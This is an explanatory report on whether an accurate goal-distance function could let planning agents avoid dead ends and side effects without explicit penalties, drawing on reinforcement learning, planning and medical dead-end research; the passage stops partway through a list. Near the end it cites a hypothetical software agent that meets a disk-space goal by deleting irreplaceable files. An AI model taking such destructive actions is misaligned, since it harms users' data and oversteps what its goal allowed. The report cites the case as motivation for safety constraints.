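# Whether a good distance function over states could replace explicit penalties for danger in planning agents

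## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A planning agent chooses its actions by predicting which situations they lead to and comparing those situations. Examples include a chess program and a robot that works out a way across a warehouse. Designers usually want such an agent to reach some goal and to avoid danger on the way. To keep it out of danger, they commonly supplement the goal with either a penalty for dangerous situations or a flat prohibition.

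Alternatively, the designers could give the agent a measure of how far each situation is from the goal, and make that measure good enough that dangerous routes already count as long. The agent would then avoid danger for the same reason it avoids detours, and nobody would have to write a list of hazards. Designers could work on improving the distance measure instead, but if it failed to make dangerous routes long, a robot without the list could walk off a ledge.

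### States, goals and things to avoid

The *state space* is the set of all situations that the agent's model of the world can distinguish. If a robot's model records only the robot's position, a room with a vase on the table and the same room with the vase in pieces are the same state, so no goal, penalty or distance over states can treat them differently. If the model also records whether the vase is intact, it has twice as many states, and goals, penalties and distances can depend on the vase's condition.

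A *goal* is a state, or a set of states, that the agent's designers built it to reach. For a robot, "be at the far door" is a set, since it covers every state in which the robot is at the door, whatever has happened elsewhere in the building. A *negative goal*, or anti-goal, is a state or kind of state that the designers built the agent to avoid.

Designers have two main ways to write down a negative goal. A *penalty* makes the agent's objective (the quantity it plans to minimize or maximize) worse by some amount when the agent enters a dangerous state or takes a dangerous action. A *constraint* is a limit that the agent may not exceed, whatever it would gain by doing so. Suppose a delivery robot has a penalty worth 10 steps for crossing a wet floor. It will go round if the dry route is 9 steps longer, but cross if the dry route is 11 steps longer. If a constraint forbids crossing the wet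 floor, the robot will take the dry route however long it is, and stay where it is if there is no dry route. A constraint can also cap a probability, for example by ruling out every plan with more than a 1% chance of a fall.

Two further terms describe ways a plan can go wrong. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its goal does not specify.

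### Three routes to a door

This report uses one simple example throughout. A robot has to reach a door, has an accurate model of the building, and can take three routes.

| Route | Steps | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 6 | 5% chance of falling into a pit that has no exit |
| Past the vase | 8 | The robot breaks a vase for good |
| Detour | 12 | Nothing |

The 5% covers the whole crossing of the ledge; the other 95% of the time, the robot reaches the door in 6 steps. The robot breaks the vase every time, and doing so does not slow it down.

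Most people would usually want the robot to take the detour, but the pit and the vase are different problems. The pit is a dead end, so a robot that falls in fails at its own task. Breaking the vase is a side effect, since the robot still reaches its goal, four steps sooner than it would have by the detour. If an agent chooses its route using only a distance function, its choice depends on how that function treats a small chance of never arriving, and on whether it accounts for broken vases at all.

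### What counts as a distance

Mathematicians reserve the word *metric* for a function d that gives every pair of states a number, zero or more, and obeys these rules:

- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same state;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so the way back is as long as the way there;
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a stop on the way never makes the total shorter.

The straight-line distance in metres between two points on a floor is a metric.

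A *quasimetric* is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but may differ by direction, and here it may also be infinite. The number of steps needed to get from one state to another is a quasimetric. For the vase, one careless step leads from "intact" to "broken" and no number of steps leads back, so the distance is 1 one way and infinite the other, which no metric can represent. Much of what people call danger consists of states that are easy to enter and hard or impossible to leave, so a distance function meant to capture danger must be able to differ by direction.

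The *goal distance* of a state is the least cost, usually in steps, of getting from that state to the goal. It is 1 on the square next to the door and infinite at the bottom of the pit. Least costs obey the triangle inequality automatically, since a traveller who can get from x to y and from y to z has thereby found a way from x to z, and the cheapest way cannot cost more than that one. They also fit together from one step to the next. Write g for the goal, c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s, and s′ for the state that the action leads to. Then the distance is zero at the goal, and everywhere else

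d(s, g) = the minimum, over all actions a, of [ c(s, a) + d(s′, g) ].

An agent that has the exact goal distance hardly needs to plan. In each state it takes the action that attains the minimum, and it reaches the goal by the shortest route. But the equation assumes that every action has only one possible outcome. On the ledge the outcome depends on chance, so someone has to decide how to combine a 95% chance of a short trip and a 5% chance of never arriving into a single number.

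A *value function* assigns to each state a number for how well the agent can do from there on. The optimal value function for reaching a goal is the negative of the goal distance, so it is 0 at the door, −1 on the next square and −2 on the one behind it. A *Q-value* is the corresponding number for a state and an action together. An aside in a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP explains it as how well you can achieve your goal if you take that action in that state. Designers often express the same preference for speed with a *discount factor*, a number γ below 1 that multiplies the value of success once for each step of delay. If success is worth 1, success k steps away is worth γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, success ten steps away is worth about 0.35.

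A state's value need not reflect any like or dislike of the state itself. The essay *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives a small example. An agent begins in a state called "start" and can move to "left" or "right", where it stays forever. "Left" and "right" can have any values, but the value of "start" must equal the larger of the two. A state can therefore have a low value simply because nothing good comes after it. A penalty is a dislike that somebody adds by hand. The dispute is about how much of an agent's caution must be added by hand and how much would follow, as the value of "start" does, from a correct account of where each state leads.

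### Where the question comes from

Part of the question goes back to a forum thread about what makes a system goal-directed. One reader proposed that a system is more goal-directed the more reliably it ends up in a narrow region of state space from a wide range of starting points, like a ball that always rolls to the bottom of a basin. The reader added that avoiding predators and getting around obstacles might be a further dimension of goal-directedness. The researcher who had started the thread was wary of this because it seemed to confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. A zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can, for example, is equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it.

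The reader replied that the point was instead that real animals don't only move towards goal states. They also move, or try to move, away from anti-goal states and around obstacle states. The reader illustrated an anti-goal with the same zebra, which now sees crocodiles gathered on the bank of the Nile and decides not to cross that day. The example of an obstacle was a golfer who aims a little to the right because of the sand traps on the left. The zebra is later eaten by a lion and the golf ball lands in a pond, so neither example depends on success. In the reader's view, goals attract, anti-goals and obstacles repel, and together they steer behaviour to raise the chances of both surviving and reaching the goal. *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* (Ayars, 2024) makes the same division in human desire.

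Distance to the goal can account for the danger in the golf example, but only for part of it in the zebra example. Golfers already measure distance to the hole in strokes, and a ball in the sand usually needs more strokes than a ball on the grass. A golfer who knew the expected number of strokes from every spot on the course would aim away from the sand without a separate rule about sand. The same reasoning applies to the zebra if all it wants is to be on the far bank. A zebra that dies in the river never gets there, so waiting a day may well be the quickest way across that works, and the danger from the crocodiles is just a very long distance. But the reader also mentioned survival, and a zebra presumably wants to stay alive whether or not it has anywhere to go, which distance to the far bank doesn't measure.

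A commenter on *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* described an intelligent agent as a system that generates representations of arbitrary goal states and steers towards states that match them. The commenter allowed that bodily upkeep may restrict which goal states are open to the agent, which sounds more like a constraint than an anti-goal. The essay's author thought this close to right but asked what "can steer towards" means for an agent that wants only paperclips. The author suggested that such an agent could perhaps steer towards a world without many paperclips, if the module that holds its goal can be separated from the rest of it. The author also pointed out that value functions include the worth of states as means, as well as the worth of final outcomes. Nobody in either discussion makes the strong claim, but together these remarks come close to it. An agent that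 can steer to any goal, using values that already account for what each state leads to, might have no use for anti-goals.

A blog post called *18. Positive Feedback is More Efficient Than Negative Feedback* (2025) comes closer. Its author imagines a simple agent that has to find a goal area, which attracts it strongly but only from a tiny distance away. A trainer can help by placing markers that either attract or repel the agent. One attracting marker, placed on the goal, is always enough. With repelling markers, the trainer has to enclose the agent, which takes two markers on a line, three or four in a plane, six to eight in ordinary space, and somewhere between 2D and 2^D (or more) in D dimensions. Because behaviour has many dimensions, the author concludes that people should tell others what they want from them and spend less time on what they don't want.

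The counts of repelling markers are higher than necessary. Four markers at the corners of a tetrahedron already surround a point in ordinary space, and D + 1 suffice in D dimensions if the repulsion fades fast enough. The comparison still holds, because that number grows with the dimension while only one attracting marker is ever needed. It shows that repulsion is a poor way to aim at a target. The author assumes from the outset a space with no particular hazards or complicated obstacles, so the comparison leaves open whether attraction is a good way to avoid them. If a pit lies between the agent and its one attracting marker, the agent goes straight in, because the pull acts along a straight line regardless of the ground.

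The strong thesis, that a good enough distance makes negative goals unnecessary, is a reconstruction from forum discussion, control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). It would be unfair to attribute it to researchers who have shown only the much weaker result that a certain distance yields shortest paths.

### Three jobs for a distance

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "distance" itself, which people use for three different jobs.

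A distance can define the agent's whole objective, which is then to bring that distance to zero. This is natural if a goal is, as in *On Goal-Models*, a model of how the world should be, which the facts can be nearer to or further from. Any mistake in a distance used this way is a mistake about the goal, so an agent whose distance ignores vases will ignore them too.

A distance can also guide the agent's search for a plan. The route-finding method A* adds the cost of a partial route so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and extends the route with the lowest total first. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* still returns a lowest-cost route, because the estimate affects only the order in which it examines routes. A crude estimate just makes the search slower. The straight-line distance to the door is therefore safe to use as the estimate even when there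 is a pit in the way, provided that the costs take account of the pit. An agent that simply walked in whatever direction reduced the straight-line distance could walk into the pit.

The remaining use of a distance function is to measure how much the agent has changed the world. It compares the present state with the state before the agent acted, or with the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, without reference to the goal. TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, defines an impact measure as a means of evaluating and penalizing change in the world, and calls it "not a replacement for a utility function" (which scores states by how desirable they are) but an extra precaution added to one. A distance used this way is part of a penalty, so it gives little support to the view that distances can replace penalties. Somebody must also decide which changes count, because a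 robot that crosses a room displaces a lot of air and may also displace a vase.

The strong thesis concerns the first job. A result about search, or about measuring change, supports it only with some further argument.

There are three views. The first is that a good enough distance function makes negative goals unnecessary, the second is that danger needs its own representation, and the third is that distances and penalties are the same information in different forms. They differ on four points: whether one function can represent both the goal and the obstacles, whether a single number can express how much risk is acceptable, how to handle harm that does not lie between the agent and its goal, and whether designers can trust a learned distance near danger.

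## The case that a good enough distance makes negative goals unnecessary

The claim that a good distance makes negative goals unnecessary is most convincing when the distance is exact, meaning that it gives the least cost of reaching the goal from each state. A designer who writes a list of hazards has to think of things as different as a pit, a flat battery and a door that locks behind the robot. The exact distance already accounts for all of these, because each makes the goal very far away or impossible to reach from some states. The designer still needs an accurate model of the building, but doesn't have to list the hazards separately.

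### Why least cost is a quasimetric

The argument that least costs obey the triangle inequality also works when outcomes depend on chance. Let d(x, y) be the smallest expected cost of getting from x to y among plans that are certain to arrive, or infinity if no such plan exists. Every step has a positive cost, so d(x, y) is zero only when x and y are the same state.

The distance d satisfies the triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). If either distance on the right is infinite, the inequality holds trivially. Otherwise, one plan is certain to take the agent from x to y at an expected cost of d(x, y), and another is certain to take it from y to z at an expected cost of d(y, z). The agent can follow the first plan until it reaches y, then switch to the second. This combined plan is certain to reach z, and its expected cost is at most the sum of the two (less if the agent can pass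 through z before reaching y). The best plan from x to z has an expected cost no higher than this. Since d(x, y) need not equal d(y, x), d is a quasimetric but not necessarily a metric.

The proof assumes that the agent uses the best plan for each leg. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that the costs of following a fixed policy may violate the triangle inequality. For example, a robot might handle two short trips well but waste time when it has to make the whole trip at once.

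Wang and colleagues also prove a converse, that every quasimetric is the goal distance of some possible world. One such world lets the agent jump directly from any state x to any state y, with each jump having length d(x, y). By the triangle inequality, no chain of jumps is shorter than the direct jump, so the goal distance in this world is exactly d. Their theorem covers finite distances, but the construction also works for infinite ones if the agent has no jump where d is infinite.

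This converse means that being the right kind of distance does not make a distance safe automatically. A floor plan that leaves out the pit also has a goal distance that obeys all the rules, but it is the goal distance of a different building. "Good enough" therefore has to mean accurate about the world the agent is actually in.

### Looking one step ahead

An agent with the exact goal distance still needs to compare only its next actions when outcomes depend on chance. Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent picks the action with the smallest value of

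c(s, a) + the sum, over all s′, of T(s, a, s′) · d(s′, g).

The first term is the cost of the action, and the second is the average remaining distance afterwards. Because d already accounts for everything that could happen later, a deeper search would give the same answer.

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a property called planning invariance. An agent has this property if it takes the same action when aiming for a distant goal as when aiming for a suitable waypoint on the way. They prove that an agent that always takes the action with the smallest quasimetric distance to its goal can have this property. If w is a waypoint on a shortest route, then d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g), so a best first step towards w is also a best first step towards g.

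Planning invariance is a kind of consistency, so an agent can satisfy the definition and still be wrong. If a robot's distance function doesn't account for a pit, waypoints chosen with that function can lead the robot through it. Extra planning helps only if it adds information that the distance function lacks.

### How danger gets into the numbers

At the bottom of the pit, every action takes one step and leaves the robot in the pit. Its distance d to the goal must therefore satisfy d = 1 + d, which no finite number does, so the distance is infinite. The designers didn't have to mark the pit as bad, but they did have to count time spent waiting as part of the distance. If waiting added nothing, the equation would be d = d, and a distance of zero would satisfy it.

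The three-route example shows how this affects a choice. Without a discount factor, the expected numbers of steps are:

- past the vase: 8;
- detour: 12;
- ledge: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × ∞ = ∞.

The robot goes past the vase and stays off the ledge. It avoids the pit although nobody told it that pits are bad, and it does so only because a robot in a pit never gets to the door. (It also breaks the vase.)

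Crossing the ledge takes an infinite expected number of steps, but a state near the ledge can still be a finite distance from the goal. A robot at the near end, for example, can turn around and take another route. A state is infinitely far from the goal only when every route there carries some risk of failure. If the robot is halfway across and turning back is as risky as going on, its expected number of steps is infinite, even if the door is three steps away and the robot is very likely to reach it.

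Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, developed the theory for cases like this. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of making a series of decisions when outcomes are uncertain. The usual theory of shortest paths in MDPs assumes that some plan is certain to reach the goal from every state, which rules out dead ends. They object that a Mars rover, or a robot in a building with stairs, can fail permanently. Their mildest extension allows dead ends if the agent starts in a known state and has at least one plan that is certain to succeed from there. The three-route example meets both conditions.

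In this setting, certain search methods work without a list of states to avoid. They start with estimates of the remaining distance that are too low and raise them by repeatedly applying the equation for d. The estimates for dead ends grow without limit while the others converge, so the search rejects plans that lead into dead ends. In the three-route example, the estimate doesn't have to grow very large. Once a trip that ends in the pit counts as more than 46 steps, the ledge has an expected length of more than 8 (0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 46 = 8), and the path past the vase looks better.

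A simpler method, which updates every state in turn until all the numbers stop changing, never finishes, because the number for the pit keeps rising. One remedy is to find the dead ends first. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) does this by giving a reward of 0 for ordinary steps and 1 for reaching the goal. The highest total reward that the agent can expect from a state is then its best chance of ever reaching the goal from there. For the robot, this is 1 where the three routes begin and 0 in the pit. The dead ends are exactly the states where it is 0, so nobody has to label any state except the goal.

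I think of a list of hazards as a record of what the designers foresaw.

 The calculation also finds dead ends that nobody foresaw, provided that the model contains the events that lead to them.

This all relies on the robot having a safe alternative. If builders closed both the detour and the path past the vase, crossing the ledge and staying put would both have infinite expected cost, so the distance would no longer favour either. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Everest, where every plan carries some chance of death and therefore has infinite expected cost. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) makes the same objection to learning methods that minimize the expected number of steps, because they assume that the agent always reaches the goal eventually, and in practice it often doesn't.

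The triangle inequality still holds in these cases, because an infinite distance can't exceed the sum of two legs when one of them is also infinite. But a distance that is infinite almost everywhere is useless for choosing a route. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a replacement that uses discounted probabilities of reaching the goal and remains a quasimetric when outcomes are random. However, discounting can change which route the robot chooses, so it may no longer refuse to cross the ledge.

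### Dead ends in hospital records

A dead end can be hard to recognize from experience because the failure may come long after the mistake. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that enter a dead end and keep acting for some time, although every action eventually leads to a bad outcome. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for the same pattern in intensive care, where a dead end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

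Their method learns two value functions from past records, both without discounting. The first gives 1 for recovery and 0 for everything else, so its exact value is the patient's highest achievable chance of recovery, and a dead end scores 0. The second gives −1 for death and 0 for everything else, so its exact value is minus the lowest achievable chance of death, and a dead end scores −1. The recovery function fits the strong thesis well because it identifies dead ends with only the good outcome labelled. The death function labels the bad outcome, so it looks much more like a negative goal.

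If every hospital stay ends in either recovery or death, the lowest achievable chance of death is 1 minus the highest achievable chance of recovery. Anyone who has one exact function can therefore work out the other, so the labels for death are redundant, as the strong thesis predicts.

Negative goals stop being redundant if an agent can become permanently unable to reach its goal without being destroyed. Suppose two robots are meant to reach a door, but one is stuck in an empty cupboard and the other lies smashed at the bottom of a pit. Neither will ever reach the door, so both are infinitely far from it. A function that gives −1 for being smashed distinguishes the two robots, but the distance to the door doesn't.

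Hospital stays have only two outcomes, but the team learned both functions because networks trained on limited data make errors. The recovery network can help confirm a dead end that the death network has flagged. The data covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. The 25 possible treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of drugs that raise blood pressure. Of the treatments given to patients who died, the method flagged more than 12% as harmful 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It also found that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours beforehand, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

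These figures are evidence that values learned from outcomes can reveal danger before the outcome occurs. They can't prove that a flagged patient was beyond help, because the records show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. The team didn't test the method on a second hospital's data or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

Fatemi and colleagues then use the death function to cap the probability of choosing a treatment at the best chance of a good outcome that remains after it. If a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death 80% of the time, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. At the ledge, where the robot has a 5% chance of falling, this rule would let it cross on up to 95% of its trips. Minimizing expected steps without discounting also identifies the pit, but it would never let the robot cross while a safe route was open.

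### Why the distance has to depend on direction

A true metric can't represent the pit any better than it can the broken vase. A square of floor beside the pit is five steps from the door. Falling in from there takes one step, so a metric puts the square and the pit 1 step apart in both directions. By the triangle inequality, the pit is then at most 1 + 5 = 6 steps from the door. That is closer than the robot's starting point, which is 8 steps from the door by the path past the vase. An agent that relied on this metric would have no reason to avoid falling in.

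A quasimetric avoids the error by assigning an infinite distance to the way out. It can also represent milder asymmetries, such as the mountain in *Learning Temporal Distances* that is harder to climb than to slide down.

A designer with only one goal in mind can use a symmetric distance that is correct for journeys to that goal, but it will be wrong for nearly all others. The designer sets f(x) to zero at the goal and to a positive number at every other state, then defines the distance between two different states x and y as f(x) + f(y), as though every journey had to pass through the goal. This is a true metric, and the distance from any state x to the goal is f(x), which the designer can make as large as necessary for the pit. But this also makes the distance from the floor to the pit very large, although falling in takes only one step.

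An experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained agents to drive a car in a hilly landscape, fits this pattern. Agents using a symmetric distance reached the usual goal, a single hilltop, about as well as agents using a quasimetric, but across nine different goals they scored 73 while the quasimetric agents scored 86. A distance that depends on direction therefore matters most for an agent that has to reach whatever goal it is given, and such an agent would also save the most work by reusing a single distance.

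### Moving towards and moving away

Some of the thesis's appeal comes from the idea that goals and beliefs take the same form. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models*, a post from February 2026, draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats both as models that generate observations and actions. Because they share this form, Ngo can speak of a distance between them. Ngo's example is a rocket locked onto a target. The rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects its path, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

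Ngo doesn't claim that this makes negative goals unnecessary, and calls the idea inchoate. Parts of the post count against that claim. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has an ideal in mind, but Ngo thinks it may be very hard to score how far a particular cathedral is from that ideal, or to choose between an X% chance of one cathedral and a Y% chance of another. The robot has to make this kind of comparison when it weighs a risky 6-step path against a safe 12-step one.

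Ngo also thinks steering makes most sense close to the goal. A high school student who wants to run a major company must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. The robot is in a similar position when it chooses a route. If it only corrected its heading, as the rocket does, it would go straight towards the door and into anything dangerous on the way. Goal-models are an account of what it could mean to move towards a goal, but the strong thesis also needs a number that includes the effort and risk of getting there.

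Another argument is that avoiding things can't direct an agent to a particular target, except perhaps in a one-dimensional world. A forum commenter credits this argument to a post by Malcolm Ocean. For example, beacons that a walker avoids can't reliably guide the walker to an exact spot in an open field. A ring of them around the spot may pen in a walker who starts inside it, but it will keep out a walker who starts outside. A single beacon that attracts the walker to the spot works from anywhere in the field.

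The blog post *Positive Feedback is More Efficient Than Negative Feedback* relies on the same idea when it counts repelling markers. Its formulas give 20 and 1,024 markers in ten dimensions, but 11, one more than the number of dimensions, are enough to surround a point.

At least D + 1 markers are needed, because with D or fewer the agent always has a direction in which it gets no closer to any of them. In a plane with two markers, for example, it can back away from both or, if they are on opposite sides, move at right angles to the line between them. With D + 1 markers at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions, the arrows from the centre to the corners cancel out, so moving away from some corners means moving towards at least one other.

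Surrounding the agent with markers still may not hold it in place. If their repulsion in ordinary three-dimensional space fades no faster than the inverse square of the distance, the agent can slip out between them, however many there are. Fixed electric charges can't hold another charge still in empty space for the same reason.

Both arguments show that negative goals can't replace a positive one. Neither supports the strong thesis that a positive goal makes negative ones unnecessary. When the task is to stay out of a pit, a negative goal works better, because one sufficiently strong repelling marker on the pit is enough in any number of dimensions, while the single attracting marker can pull the agent in.

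The exact goal distance does lead the agent around the pit, but it contains far more information than a single marker because it assigns a number to every state. A building with 1,000 squares and a vase that may be whole or broken has 2,000 states, so a single goal requires 2,000 numbers. Those numbers account for the pit only if they were computed from a model that includes it.

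## The case that danger needs a representation of its own

The arguments for representing danger separately mostly concern agents that are still learning, have a poor model of the world, or work for people who disagree about what counts as harm. These arguments come from philosophy, neuroscience and automated planning, and few were made with distance functions in mind.

### Approach and avoidance

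In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that the difference between positive and negative motivation means little if goals are reward functions, because it depends on where one sets zero. But if goals are models of the world, as in predictive processing, Ngo finds the difference very sharp, because a model can depict something to move towards or something to move away from. A robot might have one model of itself at the door and another of itself in the pit, and it would have to move towards the first and away from the second.

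A commenter compared this to "run and tumble" movement, in which an organism keeps its course while things are going well and picks a new direction at random when they are going badly. The commenter suggested that the human sense that an idea is good or bad descends in an unbroken line from a worm-like ancestor's signal of whether things were going well. If the idea of standing up appeals to you, you stand up; otherwise, a half-random thought replaces it. So only "good" determines what the organism does next, since "bad" just stops what it is doing.

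The same commenter explained how a single number could produce both behaviours. The organism estimates how well a random new course would turn out, and tumbles when its present course looks worse. Suppose a robot's current route will take 12 more steps. It should keep going if a random new route would take 20 steps on average, but tumble if the average is 9. An agent with the exact goal distance never has to tumble, because it already knows which action is best. The asymmetry comes from not knowing the alternatives, and a distance with a threshold can reproduce it.

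Another remark in the thread is harder to capture with a distance function. A commenter found the word "evil" useful for things one should move away from even if one can't predict exactly how they would be bad. Suppose somebody tells the robot to keep out of the corridor with the vase but gives no reason. The robot's model contains nothing wrong with the corridor, so the door is still 8 steps away by that route and 12 by the detour. Recalculating the distance won't help, because the warning is about something the model leaves out.

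A defender of distance can answer that the warning is evidence and belongs in the model. But if the designers model it as a 1% chance that the corridor is a dead end, the expected number of steps becomes infinite, so even the vaguest rumour rules out a route. If they model it as a delay instead, they have to choose its length, and anything over 4 steps sends the robot on the detour. Nothing in the building determines that length, so the designers are in effect adding a penalty by hand.

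### Better than neutral, worse than neutral

Philosophers disagree about whether attraction and aversion are one attitude or two. Descartes thought they were one, because anyone who seeks riches necessarily avoids poverty. Ayars argues that they are two, giving the example of a guest who crosses the room at a party to talk to someone. The guest may be drawn to that person or may just be afraid of seeming antisocial. The guest does the same thing in both cases but has a different kind of desire.

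Ayars proposes that being attracted to something means seeing it as better than neutral, and being averse to it means seeing it as worse than neutral. Winning a million dollars tomorrow would be good and having a toothache would be bad, but not winning and not having a toothache are both neutral. The difference between attraction and aversion can't be whether the desire has a "not" in it, since wanting pie is the same as wanting not to lack pie. A satisfied attraction tends to bring delight and a satisfied aversion relief, but Ayars thinks these feelings are effects of the difference, so they can't be what it consists of.

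Ayars's main evidence is about what makes a life feel meaningful. A professor who teaches only to avoid being fired, and does research only because she fears being insignificant, may avoid everything she fears and still find her life empty. Ayars also imagines an activist motivated only by hatred of injustice. A painless end to the world would satisfy every desire behind the activism, because no injustice would remain.

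An agent with only attraction would have the opposite defect. It could rate reaching the door as good, but it could rate nothing as worse than neutral, so ending up broken in a pit would be no worse than staying put. Discounted success has this defect because every failure is worth 0. Suppose that only the ledge is open and γ = 0.9. Crossing is worth 0.95 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.50, and staying put is worth 0, so the robot crosses. It would cross even with a 99% chance of falling, because 0.01 × 0.9⁶ is about 0.005, which is still more than 0.

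Adding an aversion to being smashed, worth −1, changes this. Crossing the 99% ledge is now worth about −0.98, so the robot stays where it is, though it still crosses when the risk is 5%. However, the designers could get the same choices by instead adding an attraction to being intact, worth +1. Staying put is then worth 1, crossing the 99% ledge about 0.02, and crossing the 5% ledge about 1.45. Ayars concedes that preference alone may be enough to explain action, and that the theory of rational choice may not need to distinguish attraction from aversion either.

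The concession removes most of the argument's force for robots, unless it matters how their lives feel to them. But the distance to the door is still not enough on its own. The designers had to add something to it in both versions, because a robot in a cupboard and a robot in pieces are equally far from the door. The robot needs a ranking of the ways it can fail, but it doesn't need an attitude of aversion if it gets the ranking another way.

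A commenter in Ngo's thread offered a mathematical version of the neutral point, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility. In this theory, a statement that is certain to be true has utility 0, because it is no news to the agent. It follows that for any event X with a probability strictly between 0 and 1,

P(X) · U(X) + P(not X) · U(not X) = 0.

If falling has a probability of 5% and a utility of −95, not falling has a utility of +5. Falling is terrible news and not falling is mildly good news, which matches how people usually feel about accidents. But once the probabilities are known, either utility determines the other, so the agent needs to store only one. The neutral point also moves with the agent's expectations, whereas Ayars's is fixed.

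### Learning what not to do

Engineers usually give a robot one controller and code punishments as negative rewards. Some evidence suggests that brains have a separate system for punishment. The reason may only be that negative quantities are awkward to implement in biology, but Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, looked for a computational reason to keep reward and punishment separate.

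The argument starts from Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns the values of its actions, called Q-values, from experience. Each update assumes that the agent will take the best available action afterwards. A robot at the edge of a pit therefore gets the same value as it would on open floor, if the correct next step is the same and the robot never slips. That is fine if the robot always takes the correct step, but a robot that is still learning has to try other actions, and one of them leads into the pit.

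Elfwing and Seymour's method, MaxPain, learns a second set of predictions in parallel, based on the worst case. Let r be the reward for an action and p the pain it causes, both zero or more. The two predictions then move towards these targets:

- for reward, r + γ · (the largest reward prediction among the next actions);
- for pain, p + γ · (the largest pain prediction among the next actions).

Both rules take a maximum, but for pain the maximum is the worst thing that could happen. The agent scales and combines the two predictions to choose an action.

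A small example shows what the second prediction, of pain, adds. At a fork, one passage runs along the edge of a pit and reaches the door in 10 steps, while the other stays one square further from the pit and takes 12. Moves never fail by chance. With γ = 0.9, the reward predictions are 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) for the shorter passage and 0.9¹² (about 0.28) for the longer one, so an agent that uses only these takes the shorter passage. Suppose falling counts as a pain of 1, and the agent could fall on its second step in the shorter passage or on its third in the longer one. Discounted in the same way, the pain predictions are about 0.81 and 0.73. An agent that subtracts pain from reward with equal weights takes the longer passage, but one that gives reward 60% of the weight takes the shorter one.

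One set of Q-values couldn't do this, because it is computed using a single choice of next action and so can't reflect both the best plan and the worst plan. A learning agent therefore has a reason to keep two predictions. Designers still have to choose the weight, just as they choose the size of a penalty.

The pain prediction in this example is itself a distance, since it depends only on the smallest number of steps to the pit. An agent that has learned the distance between every pair of states already has that number and needs only a label marking the pit as something to avoid. A defender of distance can also argue that if the robot sometimes slips, its model should include the slips, and the distance along the lip will then reflect the risk of falling in. That answer works once the robot knows how often it slips. MaxPain is meant for the period before that, but its caution ignores probabilities,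 so a pit that the robot could enter only on purpose counts as much as one that it could easily slide into.

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) does without rewards. Ameloot's example has one state and two actions. Action a always gives +1. Action b alternates forever between equally long runs of +5 and −10, so it averages −2.5 and the agent should avoid it. In a simulation with runs of 800 tries, Q-learning never settled, and its estimate for b kept swinging between the two outcomes. The agent moved its estimate a quarter of the way towards each new result, so after ten more tries the earlier estimate counted for only about 6% of the new one.

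Ameloot's alternative, A-learning, flags an action as dangerous the first time it leads to an aversive signal, and never removes the flag. It also flags any action that leads to a state where every available action is flagged. The flags can therefore spread backwards from the harm to states that look harmless but offer no reliable escape. The agent may have to start avoiding these states very early. In the example, A-learning flags b after the first bad result and never flags a.

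A learner that gave all past outcomes equal weight would also end up rejecting b, though Ameloot objects that such a learner adapts more and more slowly. Permanent flags, however, can eventually rule out every route. If the 12-step detour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong on each trip, a robot would have a 63% chance of flagging it within 1,000 trips. If it had already flagged the other routes, it would then have none left. Ameloot counts an agent as optimal only if it eventually avoids aversive signals forever, which no agent can do in a world where every action carries some risk.

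Ameloot also suggests that a robot could learn to move boxes quickly if it received an aversive signal whenever it exceeded a time limit. This is an exception to the argument that avoidance can't direct an agent toward a target. The time limit rules out every outcome except the boxes arriving on time, so it directs the robot as well as an attracting beacon would, whereas a repelling beacon rules out only one spot.

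Research on people gives only modest support to separate systems. Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, describes pain as a reinforcement learning signal that mainly serves to direct behaviour away from harm, both immediately and in the long run. Such a signal could feed one controller or two. Leng, Ritz and colleagues, in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, studied how people adjust their mental effort when they stand to gain or lose. Rewards and penalties had different effects on how fast people gathered evidence and how much they required before answering. But a model that maximizes a single quantity, reward per unit of time, predicted both patterns. People were also rewarded for correct answers and penalized for wrong ones, so the difference may come from what triggered the incentive rather than from whether it was positive or negative.

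### Conditions that a planner may not break

Researchers in symbolic planning, where a program reasons about explicit statements such as "the file exists", have built separate representations of danger since at least the 1990s. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent that receives an order to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of condition to prevent such things:

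- *dont-disturb(C)*: if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan;
- *restore(C)*: if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

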